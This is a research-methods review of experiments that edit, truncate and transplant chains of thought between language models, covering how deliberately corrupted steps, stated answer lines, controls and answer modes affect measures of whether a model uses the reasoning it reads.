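von Recum and colleagues told their editing model that it was "an evil mathematician" and asked for one plausible but wrong next step, in the style of the steps before it. They did not ask for a particular wrong answer. One of their problems is to find a two-digit number that, with a 5 written in front of it, becomes a number 12 less than nine times the original. Their printed example of a wrong step sets 500 plus the original number equal to 12 less than nine times the original. That is in fact correct, and it leads straight to the answer, 64. If a model carried on from this step to 64, it would look as though it had recovered from an error that was never there.

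Han, Lee and Do had OpenAI's o3 write flawed reasoning towards one specific wrong answer, along with an explanation of the flaw. GPT-5 then checked whether the reasoning was enough to lead a reader to that answer, was otherwise coherent, contained a believable mistake and, on multiple-choice questions, supported only one wrong option. The check removed 1,313 of 8,499 items, including 36% of those for code. Human reviewers judged a sample of 70 items, with two reviewers per item, and accepted the flawed reasoning in 126 of 140 judgements. They accepted it in only 15 of 20 judgements for mathematics and 13 of 20 for code. These samples are small, but they suggest that people should check edits by hand, especially for mathematics and code.

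o3 worked from the question and did not edit a chain that the tested model had written. That is fine for testing whether a model follows reasoning it receives. In a transplant test it would make both models readers, so there would be no writer to compare.

### Position, later text and style

An error in the last step, such as "half of 28 is 15", puts the wrong answer just before the model has to give its own, so the model can simply copy it. An error in the first step gives the model more chances to detect it. von Recum and colleagues edited chains at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of their length, and found that earlier edits tended to do more damage. Their models could continue reasoning after the edit, so the pattern may differ when a model has to answer immediately. It makes sense to try several positions and report the results for each separately.

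The experimenter also has to decide what to do with the steps after the error. If the experimenter leaves them unchanged, they may still contain the correct values, which the model could use. If the experimenter changes them to match the error, both models receive the same complete and misleading chain. The experimenter can also delete them and let each model write its own, as von Recum and colleagues did, and as Lanham and colleagues did in their mistakes test. This is a natural way to study recovery, but the writer and the reader then answer from different text, so a sensitivity gap could come from how they continue the chain instead of how they use the edited step. If one model writes the continuation and both receive it, they answer from the same text.

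Edits can also change a chain's length and style by accident. In the mathematics data from Han, Shi and colleagues, the correct chains average 50 words and the flawed ones 79. Nearly all of the difference comes from the filler category, which averages 235 words. Without it, the flawed chains average about 51 words, so dropping that category would be almost enough to produce a length-matched set.

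*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* offers useful instructions for preserving style. GPT-5 had to make a chain imply the opposite answer through minimal changes, such as negations and swapped words, while keeping its length and style. It also had to avoid stating the new answer, because the model given the edited chain could then have copied it.

### Controls

The most basic control is to run the unedited chain again. The experimenter should cut it at the same place as the edited chain and give it to each model in the same format. Otherwise a change in the answer might come from the cut or the format. Each model needs its own repeated runs, because one may be less consistent than the other. If the experimenter always takes the model's most likely next token, the repeats will normally be identical and can't be used to measure this variation. Von Recum and colleagues sampled eight continuations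 of every edited chain, which is a reasonable approach to copy.

Paraphrasing a chain changes its wording but keeps its reasoning, so it should show how much of an effect comes from unfamiliar style. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing barely affected accuracy, but their chains averaged only four sentences. Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including deliberate errors. It also shortened the chains of seven of the nine models, often by about 60%. GPT-5.1 judged between 92% and 98% of the sampled paraphrases equivalent to the originals, so lost content probably explains only a small part of this.

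The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", and the models continued in that more confident style. The comparison with other edits isn't quite fair, because the paraphrase rewrote everything up to the cut, while the others changed a single step. Even so, a paraphrase that seems harmless may still harm a model's reasoning. It would be better to paraphrase only the step that the error replaces, and to keep any doubt in it.

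A shuffled passage has the same words in a different order. It can show whether a model needs connected reasoning or is using particular numbers. If the shuffled pens chain still contains 14, the model may find it there.

Inserting a passage from an unrelated problem tests how a model responds to fluent but useless text. Von Recum and colleagues inserted Wikipedia paragraphs and the openings of chains on other topics. For the pens question, a chain about train times that ends in 60 would be a good choice, because an answer of 60 would clearly indicate copying.

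### Donor chains in diffusion models

One transplant experiment shows why these controls need care. In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. They transplanted half-finished reasoning from one run (the donor) to another (the recipient), using the same model and question for both.

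Liao and Li used three models (Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each) and 150 multiple-choice questions that require combining facts from more than one source. Each prompt also included a suggested wrong answer. At step 2 of 32, they gave each run correct evidence, corrupt evidence that supported the wrong answer, or a message that no evidence was available. At step 24, they replaced the recipient's reasoning with one of five alternatives, blanked its answer and let it finish. The recipient kept its own evidence. They tested recipients with two kinds of evidence, for a total of 4,500 runs.

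| Reasoning placed in the recipient | Accuracy with correct evidence (%) | Accuracy with corrupt evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched donor (same evidence as the recipient) | 70.4 | 29.1 |
| Donor with no evidence | 61.8 | 35.1 |
| Opposite donor (correct swapped with corrupt) | 54.0 | 48.2 |
| Opposite donor, shuffled | 86.2 | 23.8 |
| Blank, so the model writes new reasoning | 96.9 | 9.1 |

The opposite donor lowered accuracy when the recipient had correct evidence and raised it when the recipient had corrupt evidence. Damage to the text can't easily explain the increase, because damage alone shouldn't make a misled model right more often. Averaged over both cases, the opposite donor moved accuracy 17.8 points towards the donor's answer compared with the matched donor.

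Shuffling did not give a neutral baseline. With correct evidence, recipients scored 86.2% with shuffled reasoning and 70.4% with a matched donor, probably because the scrambled text had little influence and the evidence determined more of the answers. This also affects the larger figure that Liao and Li report, a 28.3-point difference between the coherent opposite donor and its shuffled version. Replacing the matched donor with the opposite one accounts for only 17.8 points of that difference. The remaining 10.6 or so arise because shuffling moved answers the other way, towards the recipient's evidence. Liao and Li also note that shuffling makes text less fluent, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of meaning.

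The numbers probably won't carry over to ordinary language models. A diffusion model can fill gaps in transplanted reasoning using the text on both sides, whereas an ordinary model only adds text at the end. The questions also depended more on evidence in the context than on a long calculation. Even among these three models, the role of earlier reasoning varied. In a separate test with free-form answers, Liao and Li blanked either the answer alone or both the answer and the reasoning. With correct evidence, blanking both raised exact-match accuracy more than blanking the answer alone, by 46 points in LLaDA and 63 in iLLaDA but only 1 in Dream. The donor and recipient were always the same model, so the study can't show what happens when one model reads another's reasoning.

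Macar and colleagues moved chains from a prompt with a misleading hint to one without it. An experimenter could also move chains the other way to see whether a clean chain stops the hint from misleading the model. Giving the same chains to a second model would make this a full transplant test. The matched donor's chain is the right baseline for the opposite donor's chain, since both are coherent text from the same source.

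### Checklist for an edited chain

1. The edited step does not follow from the question and the earlier steps.
2. The later steps use the edited value, and the old value does not appear anywhere after the error.
3. The text leads to one specific wrong answer, which the experimenter has written down before running either model.
4. That answer differs from the answers both models give with the unedited chain.
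5. The text does not point out its own error or state the final answer.
6. Its length, format and level of doubt are close to the original's.
7. Someone who has not seen the question or the intended answer can work through the text and reach the predicted result.

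## Truncated chains and stated answers

A chain of thought usually ends by stating its answer. After working out that half of 28 is 14, for example, a model will often add "The answer is 14." Another model that receives this chain can get to 14 by following the calculation or by copying the number from the last line. Both give the same answer, so researchers can't tell from the answer alone whether the model used the reasoning.

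Experimenters have two main ways to tell whether a model is using the reasoning in a chain or copying its stated answer. They can cut the chain before the stated answer and see whether the model still gets the question right, or they can leave the reasoning alone and remove or change the stated answer.

### Cutting the chain in ten places

Cheng and colleagues used the first method with three writers and four readers, all open-weight reasoning models. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy when it reasoned for itself.

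| Model | Role | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Writer | 84.4 | 81.2 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Writer | 70.0 | 75.6 | 90.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Writer | 76.7 | 83.2 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reader | 45.6 | 63.2 | 61.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Reader | 40.0 | 63.4 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reader | 36.7 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reader | 15.6 | 40.7 | 8.1 |

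AIME is an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions with up to ten options. ZebraLogic consists of puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and what each person owns, so each answer is a whole grid.

The researchers split each chain into ten pieces of roughly equal length. They gave the readers the question with the first piece, then with the first two, and so on up to the full chain. To force an answer, they closed the reasoning and added a cue such as "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is". For free generation, they left the reasoning open. They took five samples at each cut and used the most common answer.

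With the full chain, the readers almost matched the writers. The average gap was 0.17 points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. This is a large improvement for a model like SmolLM3-3B, which solves only 40% of the AIME problems by itself, but it could come entirely from copying.

For each problem, Cheng and colleagues found the first cut at which a reader answered correctly and checked whether the text before that cut contained the complete answer.

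| First correct answer came before the complete answer appeared | AIME (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | ZebraLogic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force-answer | 5.5 | 64.4 | 40.1 |
| Free generation | 88.1 | not reported | 77.1 |

On AIME, 94.5% of the first correct forced answers came at or after the point where the answer appeared in the text. As the chain got longer, the four readers also improved at almost the same rate, even though their own abilities differ widely. We would expect this if they were mostly copying a number from the text.

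Free generation gave the opposite result, with 88.11% of first correct answers coming before the answer appeared in the chain. In one problem, the writer reached the answer about 70% of the way through its chain. The forced readers first answered correctly at that point or later, while several free readers had already answered correctly from shorter pieces of the chain.

The researchers found stated answers on AIME by searching for the correct number anywhere in the chain. If the answer is 12 and the chain mentions 12 early on for some other reason, the search marks the answer as stated before it actually is. This would make the 94.5% too high and the 88.11% too low. The 88.11% also seems to include problems that the reader could have solved with no help, and its answers to those don't show whether it used the text.

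Cheng and colleagues selected a smaller set of 494 partial chains that deals with the second problem. In each case, the reader had failed without any of the writer's text but succeeded with a part that did not yet include the answer. In 235 of the chains, the text mainly offered a way to approach the problem, such as an equation to set up. In 234 it contained intermediate results, and the other 25 were mixed or unclear. A language model sorted the chains, and the researchers agreed with it on 42 of the 50 they checked.

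These cases are the best evidence in the study that readers use partial reasoning. Some are probably luck, though, because a reader that sometimes solves a problem by itself gets ten more attempts at it.

On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, the readers' forced answers already differed in accuracy before they saw any of the chain, and the stronger readers mostly stayed ahead until the end, so many of their early successes probably came from what they already knew. On ZebraLogic, the complete answer is too strict a marker, because a chain fills in the grid bit by bit. On average, forced readers first answered correctly when 82.8% of the grid's entries had appeared, and free readers when 37.7% had. The forced readers still had to fill in some entries themselves, but far fewer than the free readers did.

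### Running the same cuts on the writer

Cheng and colleagues never gave a writer its own cut chain, so they did not measure a sensitivity gap. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a way to test a model on its own cut chain, using a version of Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test. Cutting the chain after each step produces a sequence of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning and Aₙ is the answer after the whole chain. An experimenter can give both models the same cut chains and compare their answers at each cut.

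*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that reasoning models kept more than 90% of their originally correct answers when they had to answer from the first 75% of their own chains, and about three quarters when they had only the first half. If the answer had already appeared by the halfway point, the model could have copied it, so the result doesn't establish that the second half of the chain was mostly unnecessary.

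Answers often appear early in a chain. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) classes a chain as answer-first if the correct answer appears within the first 20% of the reasoning. About 36% of chains met this test even in the study's answer-blind condition. Some of these matches may be coincidental, but an experimenter can't assume that the answer appears only in the last line.

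### Letting another model continue

In *Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the reader always continues the chain. The researchers used 5,000 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, with Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 70B as writers and a smaller model from each family as readers. They truncated each chain at 25%, 50% or 75% of its total log-probability, so a passage to which the writer assigned low probability counts for more than a routine passage of the same length.

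| Writer (accuracy alone) | Reader | Reader alone (%) | After 25% (%) | After 50% (%) | After 75% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (68.1%) | Gemma 3 1B | 36.3 | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B (68.1%) | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8 | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (60.8%) | Gemma 3 1B | 36.3 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (60.8%) | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8 | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.1 |

Lu and colleagues summarise the loss with a measure they call cross-model degradation:

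degradation = (writer's accuracy alone − accuracy when the reader finishes) ÷ writer's accuracy alone

A degradation of 0 means that changing models did not reduce accuracy. Degradation fell from 0.36 at the first cut to 0.06 at the last when Llama 3.1 8B continued Gemma's chains, but only from 0.41 to 0.31 when Gemma 3 1B continued Llama's. The paper also reports a relative gain for each pair, but the printed values do not follow from its formula, so it is better to work from the accuracies.

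A separate model also scored how plausible each reasoning step was. As Gemma 3 1B received more of the larger Gemma's text, its accuracy rose by 13.5 points, but the average step score barely changed, from 0.797 to 0.803. Evidently, a chain can look equally plausible whether or not it ends in the right answer.

The most useful baseline for a transplant test is the receiving model's accuracy without the transplanted chain. Llama 3.1 8B solved 47.8% of the problems on its own but only 42.2% when it continued from the first quarter of a chain by the stronger Llama 3.1 70B.

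This may be partly because the researchers put the unfinished chain in the user's message, right after the question, rather than where the model's own reasoning would go. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) reports a related problem with coding agents, models that carry out long programming tasks. When a stronger agent took over a weaker one's unfinished work, it recovered less than half of its usual quality advantage, and removing the earlier work helped.

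Lu and colleagues conclude that models continue reasoning more reliably when it comes from their own family, but the accuracies they report support this only weakly. Llama 3.1 8B continued Gemma's chains more accurately than Gemma 3 1B did at every truncation point, though Llama is also the stronger model.

A fairer test compares how much each reader gains from receiving Gemma's text instead of Llama's. At the first cut, the gain was 5.6 points for Gemma 3 1B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests a small family advantage. At the last cut, the gains were 13.3 and 13.7, so the advantage had disappeared. *CoT-X* (2025), which covers eight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, does find stronger transfer within families. It also finds that DeepSeek's chains help Qwen models more than Qwen's chains help DeepSeek models.

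Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, separate cuts that already contain the answer from cuts that don't, which Lu and colleagues do not do. They collected about 84,000 chains from 12 reasoning models and cut them at many points. Two much weaker models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, then continued from each cut for up to 1,024 tokens. Each reasoning model's score was the weak models' average accuracy over all the cuts in its chains.

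The most accurate writer, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first. When the researchers dropped every truncated chain that contained the correct answer, the ranking of writers stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.839 (1 would mean an identical order). So early answers don't explain most of the differences between writers. But a ranking can stay the same even if every score falls sharply, so the correlation doesn't measure how much of the weak models' success came from copying.

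### Removing the answer line

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Gabriel Garcia argues that many experiments that corrupt chains of thought have measured where the answer is stated instead of how much the reasoning matters.

Garcia started with GSM8K's worked solutions, which usually end with a line such as "The answer is 14." A program corrupted the first, middle or last third of each solution by adding one to numbers, swapping operations and exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus". In the pens problem, the last third might change from "Half of 28 is 14. The answer is 14." to "Half of 29 is 15. The answer is 15."

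Garcia then repeated the test after replacing the answer line with a sentence that gave no answer. These are the accuracies for Qwen 2.5 3B.

| Part corrupted | With answer line (%) | Without answer line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| First third | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| Middle third | 97.0 | 89.7 |
| Last third | 21.0 | 92.0 |

With the answer line in place, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 76 points, and corrupting the other thirds did nothing. Someone who saw only this column would conclude that the last steps of the reasoning matter most. Without the line, the same corruption cost 4 points, and the middle third became the most important. (The first column comes from 100 questions and the second from 300, but Garcia reports the same 76-point drop on the matched 300.)

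With the line gone, the model must still have been using the earlier steps of the chain. It could answer only 6% of these questions without a chain, but it got 92% right when the last third of the chain was wrong. It probably redid the final calculation from the earlier steps.

The pattern also reverses when chains never state an answer. Garcia built 60 problems with such chains, which define the important quantities at the start. Corrupting the first third of these chains cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third lowered it only to 70%. In another test on the same problems, adding a line with the correct answer raised accuracy from 16.7% to 56.7%. Adding a line with a wrong answer lowered it to zero, and the model gave that wrong answer 61.7% of the time.

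Garcia presents this as a problem for Lanham and colleagues' method, but it affects their mistakes test less directly than Garcia suggests. In that test, the model rewrote everything after the faulty sentence, so no old answer line could remain. The objection applies fully to experiments that corrupt one part of a finished chain and keep the rest, as many transplant tests would naturally do.

### Right reasoning with a wrong answer

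Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows results for 300 questions per row with Qwen 2.5 3B and 150 with Qwen3 8B.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5 3B correct (%) | Qwen 2.5 3B copied wrong answer (%) | Qwen3 8B correct (%) | Qwen3 8B copied wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| Wrong | Right | 95 | – | 98.7 | – |
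| Right | Wrong | 40 | 56 | 35.3 | 64.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 95 | 4.7 | 92.0 |

The answer line has a larger effect than the steps above it. Both models were almost always right when the line was correct, even if the steps were wrong, and usually wrong when the line was wrong, even if every step was right.

But correct reasoning still substantially reduced copying of the wrong answer, from 95% to 56% in the smaller model and from 92% to 65% in the larger one. The rows with a wrong answer line are a better test of whether the models use the reasoning than the rows with a correct one, where Garcia emphasises how little the reasoning mattered. With a correct answer line, the models' accuracy was already close to 100%, so the reasoning had almost no room to improve it.

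Inability to do the arithmetic doesn't explain the copying either. On a separate set of 200 questions, Qwen 2.5 3B got 58% right when the answer line was missing. When Garcia kept the same steps but added a line forcefully stating a wrong answer, the model followed it 87% of the time.

Larger models copied much less. The next table covers runs with the same wording of the wrong answer line and 100 questions per model.

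| Model | Correct despite wrong answer line (%) | Copied wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before instruction tuning | 9 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2 | 98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41 | 59 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 39 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94 | 1 |

The 32-billion-parameter model could answer 30% of the questions without a chain, which might explain some of its resistance. But it was evidently using the steps, because it copied the wrong answer only 1.4% of the time on the 70 questions it could not answer without a chain.

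Factors other than size also affect copying. The distilled DeepSeek model has 7 billion parameters and learned from a strong model's reasoning, yet it copied almost every time. Qwen3 14B, which Garcia tested with a more forceful wrong line, still copied 48% of the time. None of the tested models has more than 32 billion parameters, and today's leading models are much more capable, so they may copy less often.

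These differences could easily produce a misleading sensitivity gap. Suppose Qwen 2.5 32B is the writer, Qwen 2.5 7B is the reader, and the edited chain ends with a wrong answer line. The reader would change its answer on about 59% of questions and the writer on about 1%. The writer would appear to have bypassed its chain, even though it followed the reasoning more closely than the reader did. If both models were small, both might copy the line, and the gap would be near zero regardless of how either normally uses its reasoning.

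### Where the answer appears and who wrote the chain

How often models follow a wrong answer depends heavily on where it appears. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the chain to a line marked "Context:" before the question, the rate at which Qwen 2.5 7B gave that answer fell from 59% to 2%. In another test with 500 questions, models followed a wrong answer 5% of the time when it was near the start of the chain, 1% in the middle and 39% at the end. Ending the chain with a sentence that contained no answer produced no such errors in 100 questions, so an added final sentence is not enough by itself to cause them.

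The effect also occurs with non-numeric answers. On 150 commonsense questions with answers such as "grateful", Qwen 2.5 3B followed a wrong final line 76% of the time. Corrupting the last step, which contained the answer, lowered its accuracy from 82% to 29%. Corrupting the second-to-last step made no difference.

In all these tests, the models received solutions they had not written. Garcia also tested whether a model responds differently to its own chains. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote chains for 300 questions and got 147 right. When Garcia gave those 147 chains back with a wrong answer line, the model followed it 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the ready-made solutions. The difference is well within chance. This suggests that a small model is no more likely to reject an answer line in its own chain than one in a chain from elsewhere.

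Another check shows that this writer's original answer depended on its reasoning. Garcia stopped the same model after each step and asked for an answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. A writer can therefore build up its answer step by step and later copy it from the last line when given the finished chain. If an experimenter changes an earlier step and the writer's answer stays the same, the writer may be copying that line, even if it needed the earlier steps to reach the answer originally.

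### Problems caused by replacement text

The text that replaces a stated answer can itself cause errors. Garcia first replaced the answer with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." This made Qwen 2.5 7B put a minus sign in front of its answer on 94 of 100 questions, and Phi-3-mini did the same on 58. Corrupting the last third of the chain then improved accuracy, because it damaged the replacement text.

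A more neutral sentence, "The calculation above gives the result," removed most of this effect but not all of the damage. On 300 questions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 60.6% with the original answer line and 27.3% with the neutral sentence. Garcia therefore also looked at the 76 questions that the model got right in both formats. On those, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97.4 points with the answer line and 10.5 without it. This supports the main finding, although it leaves out every question on which the neutral sentence itself changed the result.

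Even reasonable replacements for the stated answer can affect accuracy differently. In a test with 500 questions, accuracy was 95% with the original chain and 75%, 61% and 70% with three neutral replacement sentences. An experimenter who tried only one of these sentences could mistake an effect of its wording for an effect of removing the answer.

The measured rate of copying also depends on whether we count minus signs. With the more forceful wrong line, Qwen 2.5 7B repeated the wrong number on all 200 questions if we ignore the sign, but on only 30% if the sign has to match. Accuracy is the safer figure here because it was zero under either rule.

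Garcia proposes three requirements for any study that corrupts chains. Researchers should show that the model does significantly better with the chain than with the question alone. They should report where the answer appears in each chain. They should also corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, since testing only one position can't show whether the model relies on the reasoning or on a stated answer. Garcia also recommends repeating the test with the answer line removed and checking whether the position most sensitive to corruption changes.

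### Altered results in reasoning models

Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, tested whether models trained to reason at length would catch a wrong result. They took chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1 and changed one or more digits in the results, leaving the working intact. They then gave the edited chains to R1 and four other models (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao). All five could reason further before answering.

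In one example, R1 had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 to get 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed one digit, turning 388 into 389. R1 then wrote out the multiplication again, with correct partial sums, and gave the altered total at the end.

The researchers scored each result with the formula

score = D ÷ (2D − C)

where D is the number of digits they changed and C is the number of those changes that appeared in the model's answer. With one changed digit, the score is 1 if the model adopts the change and 0.5 if it doesn't. On word problems, R1, Kimi and Doubao averaged 1.00, so they adopted the wrong digit every time. The average for o1 was 0.67, which means it adopted the digit in about a third of cases, and o3-mini's was 0.50, which means it never did.

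This is close to a full transplant test, since R1 wrote the chains and the other four models read them. We would expect a model that had bypassed its chain to be harder to mislead than the readers, but R1 was at least as easy to mislead as any of them. However, the test used only six word problems, and the researchers did not measure how often answers changed when the chain was unaltered. They also introduced the text to every model as "your previous thought", which was true only for R1. The experiment is best treated as a demonstration that reasoning models can copy a wrong result even when they have room to check it.

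The models were more likely to detect the change when the researchers altered more digits, probably because the result was then further from the correct one. One model found a $3,000 difference between its own total and the supplied one, and kept its own. Tests that make small changes to large numbers may therefore overstate how readily a model accepts a wrong answer.

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that models were more resistant to edits. It tested six open-weight reasoning models by editing the conclusion at the end of the reasoning, using chains from the models themselves and from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. The models often gave a final answer that disagreed with the edited conclusion, because they reasoned further while writing the answer. One possible reason for the difference is that the questions included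 graduate-level science, where a long chain may contain much that contradicts a false ending.

### When closing the reasoning doesn't stop it

Xiong and colleagues' result points to a practical difficulty with force-answer mode. A reasoning model normally produces its chain in a separate block before its reply, but it may continue working in the reply even after the block is closed. Xiong and colleagues therefore compared an immediate answer with a normal reply that could include an explanation. They count a model as relying on the supplied reasoning if it gives the same answer both ways. This measure is useful, but the answers could also match because the model copied both from the last line of the supplied reasoning.

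The way a final answer is obtained can affect accuracy considerably, even when a model works from its own chain. *VERS* (2026) let a model reason about 387 questions until it had given the same answer four times in a row, then compared several ways of finishing. Taking that settled answer gave an accuracy of about 39.5%. Closing the reasoning and letting the model write a reply gave 49.4%, and letting it continue reasoning gave 53.2%. The ten-point gain from writing a reply probably comes from extra working in the reply, so an experiment that calls this condition "force-answer" would be measuring something closer to a short free generation.

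### A procedure for separating use from copying

Suppose neither model can solve the pens problem without a chain, and both receive the truncated chain "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 28." If a model gives 14 when forced to answer immediately, it probably used the 28 and did the last step internally. If it fails then but gets 14 when allowed to continue the chain, it can build on the reasoning but needs to write down the next step. If it succeeds only when the text already includes 14, it may just be copying.

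1. Search the whole chain for the answer, including early guesses and checks, and record each position. Review the matches, because a number may appear for another reason. For answers with several parts, record when each part appears.

2. Make one version with the stated answers intact and one without them. Deleting a line is usually safer than replacing it. If the chain needs a replacement sentence, try several wordings and check each of them on chains with no other edits.

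3. Look at the last calculation too. Removing "The answer is 14" still leaves "Half of 28 is 14", so include a cut that comes before it.

4. Put the text where each model's own reasoning would go. *Allspark* (2026) describes how to do this across model families: convert the writer's tokens to plain text, remove its control markers, and encode the text again with the reader's tokenizer before placing it in the reader's reasoning block.

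5. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, with and without the stated answers, and give every version to both models. If the most sensitive part moves when the answer line goes, the original effect came largely from the line.

6. Add a wrong answer line to an otherwise correct chain and measure how often each model copies it. If the two rates differ, calculate the sensitivity gap only from chains without stated answers.

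7. Run every condition in both answer modes and report them separately. In force-answer mode, allow only the answer itself, with no explanation. In free generation, save the continuation so that it is possible to see whether the model used the supplied steps, corrected them or started again.

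## Corrupted chains given to other models

When a flawed chain doesn't state its answer, a model that reaches a wrong answer from it may have followed the flawed steps. Two studies gave models flawed reasoning written by other models and tried to keep stated answers out of it. Aggarwal and colleagues had each writing model deliberately corrupt its own chains. Pal and colleagues used chains as the writing models produced them, including the many that led to wrong answers.

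### Four writers and seven readers

Aggarwal and colleagues used four writers: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B, and 14-billion-parameter versions of Phi-4-Reasoning and DeepSeek-R1. The seven readers ranged from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.1 70B, and none had special training in reasoning. Each writer produced one chain per question, and all seven readers received it.

Each writer then got its own chain back, with instructions to act as a "saboteur". It had to add a subtle but fatal error, keep the length and tone, and leave out the final answer. In the pens problem, it might add 3 and 12 instead of multiplying them, then subtract 8 from 15. The researchers had each writer corrupt its own chain so that a separate editing model would not introduce its own style. The reader was given the chain, then the question, and had to give a final answer "using the logic provided".

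They calculated three percentages for each pair of models:

Verifiability = 100 × questions on which the reader's answer matches the writer's ÷ all questions

Correctability = 100 × questions the reader gets right with the writer's chain ÷ questions it gets wrong alone

Deceptiveness = 100 × questions the reader gets wrong with the corrupted chain ÷ questions it gets right alone

Correctability and Deceptiveness cover only the questions that all four writers answered correctly. The results below are averages over the 28 pairs.

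| Task | Questions all writers solved | Verifiability (%) | Correctability (%) | Deceptiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 833 | 96.6 | 73.2 | 49.2 |
| SVAMP | 227 | 96.0 | 73.4 | 40.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 757 | 81.9 | 64.0 | 27.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 602 | 80.5 | 74.0 | 29.9 |

Corrupted chains overturned between about a quarter and a half of the readers' correct answers. Memorisation probably doesn't explain this, because the rates were similar on newly written versions of the four tasks (50.1%, 42.7%, 20.8% and 27.8%).

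The first two measures are inconsistent. Falcon 3 10B matched the writers on 97% of the 1,319 GSM8K questions, so it disagreed with them on about 40. But without the chains, it failed 688 of the 833 retained questions, and the chains corrected only 49% of those. That leaves about 350 wrong answers on questions the writers got right, so the reader must have had different text or a different prompt in the two tests. The original chains ended with a stated answer, which the readers perhaps saw in the first test but not in the second. If so, the high Verifiability on GSM8K may largely reflect readers copying that answer.

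### What counts as an overturned answer

The 49.2% average weights every pair of models equally, although some pairs cover far more questions than others. On its own, Gemma 2 2B answered only 40 of the 833 GSM8K questions correctly, while Phi-4 14B answered 456. Weighting the readers by these counts lowers the figure to about 41%. Even Llama 3.1 70B got only 304 right, which suggests that the readers had to answer without writing out any working. The test therefore covers mostly questions easy enough to answer directly.

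On its own, Gemma 3 12B correctly answered 50 of 757 four-option questions from ARC-Challenge. Random guessing would get about 189 right, so many of its answers were probably in the wrong format. Its Correctability of 95% on that task may be mostly because the chain got it to answer in the right format.

Aggarwal and colleagues don't report how many correct answers the readers lost after an uncorrupted chain, or when they simply answered again. Deceptiveness therefore differs from sensitivity, which subtracts the changes that happen without an edit, and these can be frequent. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to reconsider exam questions on which several copies of the same model had disagreed. With no new information, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers, GPT-4o 37% and Qwen3-Plus 74%. The rates would be lower on ordinary questions, but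 an experimenter who ignored such changes could mistake an unstable reader for one that follows reasoning closely.

DeepSeek-R1's results give a rough upper limit for this background rate. R1 often declined to corrupt its chain and returned a correct one instead, yet readers still lost between 11% and 17% of their correct answers after reading its text. If corrupted chains overturn at least as many correct answers as correct chains do, R1's correct chains alone would have overturned no more than that. The other writers' corrupted chains overturned at least 23% on every task, so the corruption itself probably had an effect.

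The corruption prompt didn't ask for a particular wrong answer, so the results don't show whether the models reading the corrupted chains followed the error or got confused. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. They gave five models source material for each question, such as passages or a database description, and a message containing another model's answer and reasoning. Of the 2,667 answers that the models got right without the message, 297 (11.1%) became wrong with it. In 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined, the model had adopted the specific wrong answer in the message.

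Answering the question a second time couldn't explain this effect. On a database task, GPT-4o mini lost 17 correct answers when it saw the message and 2 when it made the same number of attempts without the message. But these messages usually stated their answers, and *The Last Word Often Wins* showed that readers often copy a stated answer even when the steps contradict it. The 94% is therefore good evidence that readers follow messages, but weaker evidence that they follow the reasoning in them.

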